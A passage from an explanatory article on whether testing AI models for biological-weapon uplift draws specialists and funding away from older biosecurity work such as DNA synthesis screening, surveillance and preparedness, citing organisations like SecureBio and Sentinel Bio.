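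A more basic objection is that a lack of skill doesn't explain why biological attacks are so rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet the 2001 anthrax letters remain the deadliest bioweapon attack in its modern history. In the article, Steph Batalis of Georgetown University says that having the skills "doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon". If few people want to carry out an attack, surveillance and preparedness are a better investment than model tests or DNA screening, because they also help in natural outbreaks. The counterargument is that a model could give the skills to the few people who do want to attack, and one success might be enough to start a pandemic.

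### A small pool of specialists

The two communities more plausibly compete for people's time than for public money. The same few specialists can design an uplift trial, review a DNA-screening standard or advise a health ministry, but not all at the same time. Righetti encountered this shortage of specialists with Active Site's trial.

The older work also has gaps. Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds and promotes biosecurity, wants more than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA, or the machines that make it, to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, say that this plan requires securing laboratory machines that make DNA, yet as far as they can tell nobody works on that full-time. Competition could explain the vacancy if somebody qualified had gone to test language models instead, but the job may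 equally have been vacant before 2023.

The known careers go in more than one direction. Pannu developed diagnostic tools at Google AI before she turned to biosecurity policy. Esvelt has advised AI companies and still campaigns for DNA screening. Tessa Alexanian spent several years building an open-source screening tool and joined Sentinel Bio in November 2026 to lead its work on DNA. SecureBio, which set out to prevent pandemics, now tests AI models before their release, but its executive director also signed the June letter on screening. These individual cases, chosen because they are public, cannot show where most specialists have gone.

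Some of the work serves both fields, because testing an AI model can show biosecurity specialists which of their own defences to repair. Monrad and colleagues, for example, cite SecureBio's tests of GPT-6 Astra as a reason to think that many current screening methods may need improvement, and Sentinel Bio is supporting better ones. Sentinel Bio is also starting a programme on other physical safeguards, such as checks at laboratories that do experiments for outside customers, and says it would give DNA screening a lower priority if advances in technology made it less effective.

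Grant totals would be a better test than individual careers. Funders that support both fields, such as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), could publish how much they gave each year to model tests, DNA screening, surveillance and preparedness, starting well before 2023. Nobody appears to have published such a breakdown, and some grants would be hard to classify. For example, a grant to SecureBio for testing whether a model can help someone evade DNA screening belongs under both model tests and DNA screening. The figures would also need to show which grants came from new donors attracted by AI, because those grants don't reduce biosecurity funding if the donors would otherwise have given it nothing.
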